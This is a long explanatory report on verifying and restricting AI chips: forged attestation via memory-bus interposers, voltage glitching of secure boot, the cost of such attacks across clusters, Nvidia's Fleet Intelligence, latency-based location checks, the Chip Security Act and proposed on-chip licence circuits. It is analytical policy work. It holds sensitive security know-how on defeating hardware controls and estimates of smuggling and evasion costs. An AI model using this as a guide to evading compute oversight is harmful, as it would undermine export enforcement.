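Intel certifies this key for each machine, and attestation depends on it for both TDX and SGX, an older Intel technology that isolates part of a program. The machine had Intel's highest trust status, so the attack did not rely on missing updates. With the key, the researchers could use any computer to sign a false report that software of their choice was running under Intel's protection.

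The result on AMD was narrower. The attack recovered signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, even though the processor had a feature meant to hide encrypted data from attackers. The paper did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

The researchers passed Nvidia's attestation without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip, by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Normally the software in the confidential virtual machine checks that it is communicating with the GPU that signed the report. Someone who can forge Intel's report can replace that software without anyone outside noticing. The researchers ran two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, with no TEE protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

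How much this matters to a regulator depends on which component enforces the limit. In Petrie's design, the GPU's firmware checks the licence. A regulator could require a signed report from each chip, without needing confirmation from the host processor. A report from another GPU would carry that GPU's identity, so it would not help an owner who has to account for every chip.

Limits enforced by software on the host are much more exposed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that want to use TEEs to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. An owner with an extracted Intel key could sign a record of a small, permitted training run while their chips did something else.

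An attacker can sometimes misuse a genuine attestation without extracting a key. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on attested internet connections led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. His team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection that carries it. In every case, an attacker could let the client verify a legitimate server and then divert the client's data to a compromised one. The protocol establishes which software is running but not where. Scher and Thiergart warn of a similar problem with extracted chip keys, whose holder could fake the chip's location. Nvidia's location service also relies on attestation.

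### Why the vendors exclude physical attacks

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of current processors with an update, so these processors will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

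Intel accepted this weakness so that SGX could protect the larger memory that servers need. An earlier version, for personal computers, had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version can protect a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much.

The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer. Large providers have guards, biometric locks and cameras, and an employee would have to get an interposer past all of them to attach it. The customer mostly worries about hacked administrator accounts and other customers on the same machine, and an interposer would help neither kind of attacker. In a notice about two earlier interposer attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel advised anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

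A regulator who follows this advice cannot rely on attestation from a suspect's data centre, because the suspect employs the guards. The suspect can attach an interposer without hurrying or hiding, and can practise on servers they are willing to break.

Some blockchain networks already relied on attestation much as a regulator would, letting strangers join with their own servers as long as each server presented a valid attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, which uses TEEs, reports that every network that responded publicly to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had other controls on who could join or added them. Chuang and colleagues also saw projects move towards checking that a machine is in a known, secure building. For smuggled chips, a location check is circular, because the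 regulator wants attestation precisely when he doesn't know where the chips are.

Vendors have fixed some physical attacks. BadRAM, disclosed in 2024, made a memory module appear larger than it was, and ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* reports that it let researchers fake AMD's attestation. TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed* covers the firmware updates that followed. In December 2025 AMD released fixes for a physical attack that could run an attacker's code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that attack outside the threat model too, but offers the fixes as an additional layer of defence. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* declines to fix another physical attack, using the same argument as for TEE.fail. AMD seems to fix the physical attacks that firmware can stop and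 to rely on the exclusion for the rest.

Two attacks from 2026 suggest that the problem goes beyond one kind of encryption. One of them, Fabricked, needs no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware, it exploits flaws in how AMD's server processors route memory during start-up, and it worked every time. Vendors can't dismiss it as out of scope, because confidential computing is supposed to defend against a malicious host.

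*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an interposer that makes some writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. On TDX, the researchers used this to forge attestation reports. Their board takes minutes to install and runs at full memory speed, whereas earlier interposers for the same type of memory had to slow it down, which made them easier to notice. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch is feasible and that Intel and AMD again called the attack outside their threat models. To stop DDRop, the processor would have to check that its memory is current. Better encryption alone would not be enough, because the attack does not involve reading the encrypted data.

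| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Whose attestation it forges | Vendor's response | Source for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | Usually physical | Under $10 | AMD | Firmware update | ITPro |
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel (SGX) | Out of scope | *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel (SGX and TDX) | Out of scope | Chuang and colleagues |
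| Fabricked, 2026 | Host software only | None | AMD | Firmware update | Tom's Hardware |
| DDRop, 2026 | Brief physical | Under $200 | Intel (TDX) | Out of scope | SC Media |

### Glitching the start-up check

Secure boot rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if the owner can forge attestation reports to hide what the chip is running. An owner who has neither the signing key nor a software flaw to exploit can try to make the signature check malfunction.

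After checking the firmware, the processor either continues or halts. A very brief disturbance in its voltage at that moment, called a voltage glitch, can make it skip an instruction or misread a value and continue with firmware it should have rejected. Petrie and Aarne call this the most common physical attack on secure boot and warn that it can succeed on devices without protection against voltage glitches.

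A glitch doesn't have to work often, since the attacker can restart the chip and try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, the average number of tries is 1/p. With one success in 1,000 tries and ten seconds per restart, an unattended setup would take 10,000 seconds on average, or just under three hours.

In 2011, hackers found that a brief reset signal, sent at the right moment, made Microsoft's Xbox 360 console accept altered start-up code. They reported that about one try in four succeeded, so a console usually started within a few minutes. But each console needed its own small circuit board, soldered in place, to repeat the attack at every start.

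On other processors, a single successful glitch has given attackers much more. In 2021, Robert Buhren and three colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin used voltage glitches to run their own code on the security processor in three generations of AMD server chips. They then extracted the keys behind AMD's attestation, which let them fake reports without physical access to the target machine. The same year, Otto Bittner and colleagues glitched Nvidia's Tegra X2, a processor used in cars. The glitch reactivated a start-up program that Nvidia had intended only for factory testing, which they used to obtain firmware and the keys that decrypt later start-up stages.

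There seems to be no public demonstration of this kind on an H100. The H100 is probably a harder target, since Nvidia added countermeasures against induced faults in the preceding generations. Designers can go further by adding redundant circuits that repeat the check. But an owner with thousands of H100s can afford to ruin many of them while looking for a weak point.

### What these attacks would cost on a cluster

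If verifiers accept one extracted key for many machines, the attack scales about as well as an attack can, with c close to zero in the formula C(n) = F + c·n. The owner buys the equipment, extracts one Intel key and signs as many reports as he likes. A careful verifier would notice a whole data centre reporting with one machine's key, so the owner might have to extract a key from every host.

Even repeating the extraction on every host would be cheap. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time for a TEE.fail extraction at about 15 minutes. A cluster of 100,000 chips with eight chips per host has 12,500 hosts, so the work would take 3,125 hours. At the earlier wage of $30 an hour, the labor would cost about $94,000, or less than $1 per chip. If ordinary technicians took ten times as long as the researchers, it would still cost less than $10 per chip.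 These figures exclude developing the method, but later attackers can build on the published research.

A GPU's device key should be far harder to extract. A server's memory modules plug into sockets, where an attacker can easily insert an interposer, but the GPU's memory sits inside the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe it carries a high risk of destroying the chip, and Nvidia's threat model also excludes this kind of attack.

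In the earlier example, extracting a separate key from each of 100,000 chips cost $20,050 per chip. If verifiers checked only that a key belonged to some genuine Nvidia chip, the owner could extract one key and use it for all of them, at about $50 per chip. The regulator can prevent this at almost no cost by keeping a list of chips and rejecting duplicates.

A glitch that the owner must repeat at every start doesn't scale in the same way. Suppose that equipping one chip takes $500 in parts and four hours of labour, and that the work ruins one chip in a hundred. With chips at $30,000, the average cost is

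$500 + 4 × $30 + 0.01 × $30,000 = $920 per chip.

For 100,000 chips, this would cost $92 million and take 400,000 hours, or a year's work for about 190 people. An inspector who opened a server would see the extra hardware immediately. But $920 per chip is only 3% of the chip's price, and a state with a hidden data centre might well pay it.

Starting the cluster would also take longer. At the one-in-1,000 success rate above, a single chip takes just under three hours to start on average. A training run that needs 10,000 chips has to wait for the slowest of them, which takes about 27 hours on average even if all of them try at the same time. The owner would lose another day after a power cut, which is an inconvenience but a short delay for a large training run that lasts months.

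The owner would save most of this money and time if glitching a few chips gave him an attack that worked on all of them. The Tegra X2 result suggests this may be possible. An attacker who can read secret start-up code can search it for a software flaw, and a flaw in the boot ROM would bring the cost per chip back down to a few dollars.

### Revoking exposed keys

When a chip's key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate. This is much easier than revoking a stolen firmware signing key, because the verifier checks the list of revoked certificates without needing the owner's cooperation. A regulator could stop issuing licences to the affected chip the same day.

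But the manufacturer first has to learn of the leak. If a state secretly extracted 1,000 keys and used each one only in reports about the chip it came from, the regulator would see no duplicates.

Firmware updates can replace some exposed keys. An H100 derives its attestation key partly from measurements of its firmware, so new firmware should produce a new key, and a thief who had only the old key could not pass off his chip as up to date. An update does not help if he has the fused secret from which the chip derives its keys, because he can derive the new key too, and no update can replace a secret burned into the chip at the factory. AMD uses a similar scheme, and Buhren and his colleagues showed that with the underlying secrets they could calculate valid keys for any firmware version.

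Intel processors allow a more thorough reset, which gives the machine a new identity and invalidates approvals of the old one. However, the owner has to perform the reset, and an owner who still has the interposer can extract the new key 15 minutes later.

When an attack works on every processor of a type, the regulator could also refuse attestation from all of them. If owners had extracted keys from 1% of the machines and nobody could tell which, this would shut out 99 uncompromised machines for every compromised one. Honest owners could replace their host processors, at considerable expense, but if the regulator refused attestation from a generation of GPUs, they would have to replace the AI chips themselves.

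Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. Intel has specified a way for a machine's operator to sign a statement that it controls the machine's processor. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the tools for this had not yet shipped and AMD had announced nothing equivalent. A cloud company with a reputation to protect could usefully vouch for its own servers this way. But an owner under suspicion could sign the same statement, so the regulator would need an inspector to sign instead, and a way to detect whether anyone opened or moved the machine after the inspector left.

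## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can help a regulator locate Nvidia's chips. Of the products in commercial use, it is the closest to the reporting mechanisms that researchers have proposed, and the United States Congress is close to requiring something like it for exported AI chips. Fleet Intelligence reports on chips but doesn't limit what they can do.

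### How Fleet Intelligence works

NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for data centre operators who wanted to spot overheating, errors and failing hardware. In a technical post the following May, NVIDIA (2026) described the finished service, which works like this:

1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. It runs on the host computer and not on the GPU. Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can check what it collects.
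2. The agent sends telemetry to Nvidia's cloud service. Telemetry means routine measurements, such as each GPU's temperature, power use and workload. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* shows that the agent also sends each GPU's serial number and the server's public IP address, which identifies its connection to the internet.
3. Once a day, or on request, the agent obtains an attestation report from the GPU. Nvidia's attestation service checks it against the company's reference values and returns a pass or a fail.
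4. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download an inventory report. According to the release notes, NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, version 1.5 added reports with Nvidia's digital signature, so an auditor can tell whether a customer has edited one.

That signature proves that Nvidia's service issued the report, but the service may have received false data. The owner controls the host and can rewrite the agent to send any serial number, temperature or IP address. Attestation is harder to fake because it requires the GPU's signature, although the physical attacks on attestation apply here too.

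The service also offers attestation only for the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. It monitors Hopper chips without attestation, even though an H100 can produce attestation reports, so a regulator using Fleet Intelligence would have to trust whatever an H100 owner's computer sends. A later release added monitoring for older chips such as the A100.

### Locating a chip by delay

An IP address is weak evidence of a chip's location because the owner can route traffic through a computer in another country. Response time is harder to fake. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based services can (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, 2025).

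A delay check works best if the server sends the chip a fresh random number, starts a clock, and stops it when the signed reply arrives. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to travel both ways, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d to the chip is at most

d ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t km.

If a reply arrives over fibre after 10 ms, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. But an owner could use a radio link, which is faster than fibre because radio waves cover about 300 km per millisecond in air, so a cautious regulator would use a limit of 1,500 km.

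The owner can make a chip look farther away by holding back the reply but can't make it look closer, because the chip can't sign the random number before receiving it and no signal travels faster than light. A short delay is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby. A long delay may mean the chip is far away, the network is busy or the owner is stalling.

A regulator should therefore require every chip to send at least one fast reply to a server near its approved location. A chip would pass even if hundreds of its other replies were slow. If the regulator looked for suspiciously long delays instead, it would accuse honest owners with poor connections, and smugglers could blame their networks too.

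The method works much better far from China than near its border. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is roughly 1,900 km away, so a reply to a Singapore server within 10 ms rules out China even if the owner uses radio. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within 1.4 ms over fibre, which leaves very little time for network equipment or for the chip to produce a signature. A 5 ms signing time adds 500 km to the distance the server has to allow.

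The reply also has to come from the chip. If any program on the host could answer, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to reply while the chips ran in Shenzhen. If only the chip can sign the reply, that computer has to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which adds at least 26 ms over fibre. But if someone extracted the chip's attestation key, the computer in Singapore could use it to sign the reply itself.

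It is unclear whether Fleet Intelligence requires a GPU to sign a timed reply. Nvidia's May post doesn't mention network delay. The release notes mention latency measurements for incoming machine data, but only to monitor the service's performance. A location estimate based on unsigned replies would help an honest operator keep track of its equipment but would be poor evidence against a dishonest operator.

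### What the software cannot do

Fleet Intelligence cannot switch off a chip. According to Nvidia, the data it receives is "read only" and its servers cannot send anything back to the GPU. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that the company might see a chip in a forbidden country and still have no technical way to stop it. She doubted that an optional tool would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

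Miners needed more than a year to remove Nvidia's mining limiter completely from most cards, but an owner can avoid Fleet Intelligence by not installing it, and the GPU will work just as well. Both F and c in the cost formula are then zero, so evasion has a cost only if Nvidia or a government responds when chips fail to report.

The service receives no data from a chip that never connects. Its dashboard shows when each enrolled machine last reported, so an auditor can at least see when one stops. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that servers containing its chips often sit in boxes for weeks or months before customers set them up, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. A 30-day reporting deadline would therefore catch many honest buyers, while a 180-day deadline would give a smuggler half a year to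 move the chips and close his company.

Even after installation, some chips will fail to report for ordinary reasons. If 2% of a fleet of 100,000 were under repair or in transit at any time, an auditor would have to ask about 2,000 missing chips. The software can also report wrong data. The release notes list a bug that gave several GPUs of one Blackwell model the same serial number in the inventory. Nvidia has fixed it, but a regulator would look for such duplicates to detect copied identities.

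Nvidia does have commercial leverage. By November 2026, it reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that the software was otherwise still voluntary and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

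On 30 November, as Congress prepared to question Huang about smuggling and his relationship with an executive of a customer under investigation, Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the announcement as saying they would use it to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls within the Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

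Within a year, a maintenance tool had become part of export enforcement. Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start, which chip generations it covered or what would happen to companies that refused, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). If the requirement covered Hopper chips, the missing attestation would matter a great deal.

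Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs by the time of the announcement. At the assumed price of $30,000 each, they would be worth about $3 billion. The research group C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to a single Singapore company, Megaspeed, which American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Hardware purchases can include more than GPUs, so the two totals aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that the software still covers a small part of the market.

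### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make reporting on exported chips a legal duty. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every chip the bill covered (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

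Later drafts are looser about the method. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June gave the department a year and required a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". Another draft from the House Rules Committee allowed software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, and gave these examples:

- Someone regularly inspects or counts the chips at the customer's approved site.
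- A company with its headquarters in the United States regularly certifies that it can account for all its chips. The Commerce Department must first be satisfied that the company keeps them under continuous and secure control.
- The chip answers a ping, a short network message, so that a server can check its location.

Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The version the House committee approved also directed the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports.

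The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had readily agreed in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Infobae.

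Foster supports the bill and is the only source for these conversations, so his account needs some caution. Still, Nvidia's decision in November to require location reports from some customers makes his account more believable. The two positions may be compatible. Nvidia can probably collect locations from cooperative customers, and its representatives could truthfully have told Foster so. The association could be right that nobody has publicly tested such a system against owners who want to deceive it.

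Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). This shows that location checks can work on a large scale, but the same limitation applies, because Alphabet controls the host computers and wants the checks to succeed.

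In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that ping checks were the cheapest of the permitted methods. That is plausible, because adding another chip costs almost nothing once the software and servers exist, whereas inspectors have to travel. MIT Technology Review considered pings the hardest method to evade. That holds only if the chip signs its replies and the regulator treats a missing reply as a violation.

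Inspections may not be very expensive compared with the chips, either. If 12,500 servers held 100,000 chips and an inspector spent five minutes on each server four times a year, the work would take about 4,170 hours a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost roughly $417,000 a year, or $4 per chip, before travel. The low price of ping checks is therefore a weak reason to use them alone, especially since an inspector can notice an empty rack that a false software report would hide.

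By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had approved adding it to the annual defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, agreed on 3 December. Her sources said the act had changed little in the negotiations, but Congress had not released the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have done every year for about half a century.

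### The dispute over kill switches

The Chip Security Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not stop it from running. In May 2025, Foster hoped for chips that would not start without an export licence. Tom's Hardware described this feature as much harder to build than location checks. Foster now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a valid licence to operate an advanced chip. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* compares this requirement to a digital lock. Petrie's offline licences would be one way to enforce it.

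Nvidia has argued against such controls. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way past its protections. Nvidia said there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, because any built-in control is a vulnerability that a hacker could find and use too.

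The risk of misuse is a strong argument against a remote switch. If one command could disable any Nvidia chip, a thief who stole the key that authorizes it could shut down hospitals, banks and laboratories around the world. Criminals have already stolen signing keys from Nvidia, and the SolarWinds attack showed that a state can misuse a company's signing process without stealing the key.

The argument is weaker against an offline licence, because no outsider sends the chip a command. Someone who stole the regulator's key could not cancel the licences already on a chip. If an attacker shut down the licensing service, owners with licences in reserve would have some time to react. The check would also not be a secret backdoor, because a public law would disclose it, and auditors could examine its code.

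Some of the danger exists even without a licence check, because whoever controls Nvidia's firmware signing key could already sign an update that disables every chip it is installed on. A licence check would add to the danger by introducing new code that reads outside files, and a mistake in that code could give an attacker another way in. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the argument, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can disable. In 2021, Nvidia was less opposed to restricting its customers' hardware and sold graphics cards that limited cryptocurrency mining.

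American calls for location checks also led China's top cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about whether its products contained backdoors that would let the United States bypass their security features. Nvidia strongly denied that they did. When it announced its monitoring software in December 2025, it repeated that neither the company nor any remote actor could disable its GPUs. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could add location checks without making its products less secure.

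Publishing the agent's code helps answer the regulator's question, because customers can see what information leaves the server. But they can't inspect the GPU's firmware in the same way, and Nvidia can change that firmware with a signed update. So a suspicious government would have reason to keep worrying even if everything Nvidia said was true. If Foster's licensing bill became law, Nvidia could no longer say that its chips would keep running without American approval.

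### Which attackers it would stop

Fleet Intelligence would be most effective against a careless reseller who sells chips without asking where they are going. Nvidia or the first buyer has a record of the serial numbers. If customers have to account for those chips regularly, an audit will reveal any that are missing, and investigators can trace them to the reseller. The reseller probably has no false reports prepared and wants to keep receiving chips, so the threat of losing their supplier may be enough to make them check their buyers.

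Organised smugglers prepare for inspections, and they won't install a monitoring program on smuggled chips. American prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to China. The alleged scheme used false paperwork and empty server shells, and sent the real hardware onward after inspectors had left. Resellers in Asia have also removed physical trackers from server shipments, according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*.

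Attestation could still make smuggling harder. An empty shell cannot sign anything, so an inspector could disconnect each server from outside networks, request attestation from its GPUs and check the reports against the shipping list. The smuggler would have to keep the real chips on site until the inspector left, and regular signed reports would soon reveal that they had gone. This works only if the inspector can enter the site and the servers are unpacked. Huang said that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, after which Nvidia stopped selling to it.

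Losing a supplier matters less to a smuggler who can set up another front company. If a convincing front company costs $1 million and can buy 2,000 chips before Nvidia cuts it off, it adds $500 to the cost of each chip, less than 2% of the assumed price. If Nvidia sold new customers only 100 chips until they had reported reliably for a year, the added cost would be $10,000 per chip, or 33% of the price. A limit on early sales might therefore do more against smuggling than better monitoring software, although it would also hold back honest new companies.

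Fleet Intelligence would not stop a state from using chips it already has. The state can run them in a hidden data centre without installing the agent or connecting to Nvidia, and they will work at full speed, just as legally bought chips do. This requires no firmware flaw, stolen key or laboratory. Tracking could reduce the number of chips that smugglers deliver to the state, which may be quite valuable.

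A state's companies can also rent chips in overseas data centres, as some Chinese firms already do with Nvidia chips. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company uses over the internet will pass every location check, because it is where its owner says it is. The Commerce Department introduced rules on such remote access in November 2026, and another bill in Congress would give the department explicit authority over these rentals. To enforce the rules, officials will need to know who the cloud company's customers are, and a GPU's location doesn't reveal that.

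## Building the check into the chip's circuits

Tracking cannot stop a state from using the chips it already has, and licensing firmware can stop it only until somebody finds a flaw that can be exploited on every chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed a more robust successor to his own firmware design. The new design would move the licence check into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered across the chip. Each block would control a simple operation that the chip needs, and would disable that operation until the block received its own licence.

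### How a security block works

A chip with security blocks would go through these steps:

1. At power-on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and blocks its operation.
2. Each block generates a 128-bit random number.
3. A small controller on the chip collects the numbers, and the owner sends them to the authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of governments.
4. The authoriser signs each number with a private key. The signature is the licence for that number and no other.
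5. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory has built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. The block deducts one for every operation it performs and stops at zero.

The operation could be part of an addition, or it could send data left or right depending on the first bit of the data's address. If a few blocks stop, the chip produces wrong results.

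The random numbers also remove the need for a permanent record of used licences, which Petrie's firmware design kept in scarce fuses. But the owner needs new licences for every block whenever the chip restarts.

### What the attacker has to defeat

The check is built into the chip's circuits, so stealing the firmware binary would not help an attacker defeat it. The controller that passes the messages does run firmware, but Petrie treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted. An owner who completely took over the controller could only lose or garble the messages, which would stop his own chip. Having the circuit designs could help him look for mistakes in them, but it would not let him sign a licence.

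The main design also stores no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract. An attacker who probed a block or measured its power use would find the public key, which the authoriser could safely publish. He could try to rewire the block to hold his own public key, but he would have to do this block by block.

To use the chip, the attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. As an example with invented figures, suppose he must edit 5,000 of 10,000 blocks with an ion beam, at one edit a minute, on equipment that costs $100 an hour. The edits would take 83 hours and cost about $8,300 per chip. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and such a project could easily afford the $83 million.

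The protection therefore depends on how often an edit ruins the chip. If each edit is harmless 99.9% of the time, the share of chips that survive is

0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.7%,

so the attacker uses up about 150 chips, worth $4.5 million, for each one he unlocks. If each edit is harmless 99.99% of the time, 61% survive and unlocking adds only about $33,000 to the cost of a working chip. Petrie would put the security transistors right beside the ones they control to make edits riskier. He also points out that the features of advanced chips are smaller than the most common ion beam tools can resolve, though a state may have better tools.

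An attacker might also unlock only part of a chip. Manufacturers routinely sell processors with some faulty cores switched off, so a chip with only a tenth of its cores unlocked might still be useful. If that took 500 edits and each edit were 99.9% reliable, 61% of the chips would survive. To prevent this, many of the blocks have to control paths that all the cores share.

Glitching would also be difficult, because an attacker would have to repeat it so often. In Petrie's example each block needs two licences a day, so an attacker who glitched the blocks one at a time would have to succeed every 8.6 seconds to keep 5,000 of them open. But a disturbance that affected the whole chip might glitch many blocks at once. Petrie suggests having the blocks run their checks at random times and adding detectors that reset the allowance when they sense a glitch.

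### Checking the numbers

A compact circuit for checking signatures needs just under 9,000 logic gates, or about 40,000 transistors. With 10,000 blocks, the share of an H100's 80 billion transistors is

40,000 × 10,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block "appears tight" once designers add glitch detectors and protection against power measurements. Blocks five times as large would take up 2.5% of the chip, or the manufacturer could fit 2,000 of them into the original 0.5%. The area seems acceptable either way, but an attacker would have fewer edits to make if there were fewer blocks.

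An owner could reuse an old licence if a block ever repeated an old number. Petrie assumes 36 trillion past licences, which gives each new number a chance of

36 × 10^12 ÷ 2^128 ≈ 10^-25

of matching one of them. His own inputs (1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years) actually multiply out to 3.65 trillion. The larger figure fits 10,000 blocks per chip. Both are tiny, even against a persistent attacker. If an owner of 10,000 such chips drew a new number from every block once a second for five years, he would have about one chance in 600 million of seeing a single match.

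This holds only if the numbers are random. Suppose an attacker disturbed the generators so that only 40 of the 128 bits varied. After 50 days, his 10,000 chips would have received 10 billion licences, and about one new number in 110 would match an old one. To prevent this, Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness in each block.

Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes per request, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks it would be 160 kilobytes, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out 32 gigabytes a day, enough for a hidden channel to carry a 500-gigabyte AI model out of the building in 16 days. A suspicious owner could not tell whether the chips were leaking something, because random numbers look exactly like encrypted data. Petrie acknowledges that the traffic may worry operators of isolated data centres.

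### What remains exposed

Anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences. An update could replace the matching public key in Petrie's firmware design, but nobody can replace a key built into the wiring. He suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. The key would be in constant use, since 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need about 23,000 signatures a second. If the authoriser lost every copy of the key, all the chips would stop working permanently.

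The chip's design files and factory are attractive targets too. An attacker who altered the design could add a path that no block controls to every chip. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the audited design. If a factory had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if an attacker altered the design before the audit and the auditors missed the change, every chip would match the audited design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available countermeasures, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends several layers.

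A mistake in the block's design would be in all 10,000 copies, and no update could repair it. Many copies protect against attacks that work on one block at a time, but not against an input that every block wrongly accepts. Petrie would therefore mix several types of block on each chip. Some would use a counter in one-way memory instead of random numbers, and some secret keys instead of signatures. If three types were independent and each had a 10% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that all three did would be 0.1%. In practice the types would probably share some parts, such as the allowance counter.

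The alternatives also have weaknesses. Ansari warns that commercial equipment can read secret keys from blocks this small, though this objection doesn't apply to the main design. Petrie's figure for the area of the secret-key circuit, 20 square micrometres in an older manufacturing process, also looks far too small, since only a few dozen gates would fit.

Another type uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each monthly licence has to supply 50 that the block picks at random. Petrie calculates that after five years, with half the bits revealed, an attacker making one guess a second would need about a year to forge a licence. That seems too optimistic if the block picks new bits after every failed guess. The attacker would know half the bits and guess half of the rest correctly, so each guess would succeed with probability

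0.75^50 ≈ 1 in 1.8 million,

which takes 20 days on average. He could then forge monthly licences faster than they ran out.

Security blocks would also have no effect on chips already sold. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new security hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, older chips would stop being useful for this work between late 2030 and late 2034.

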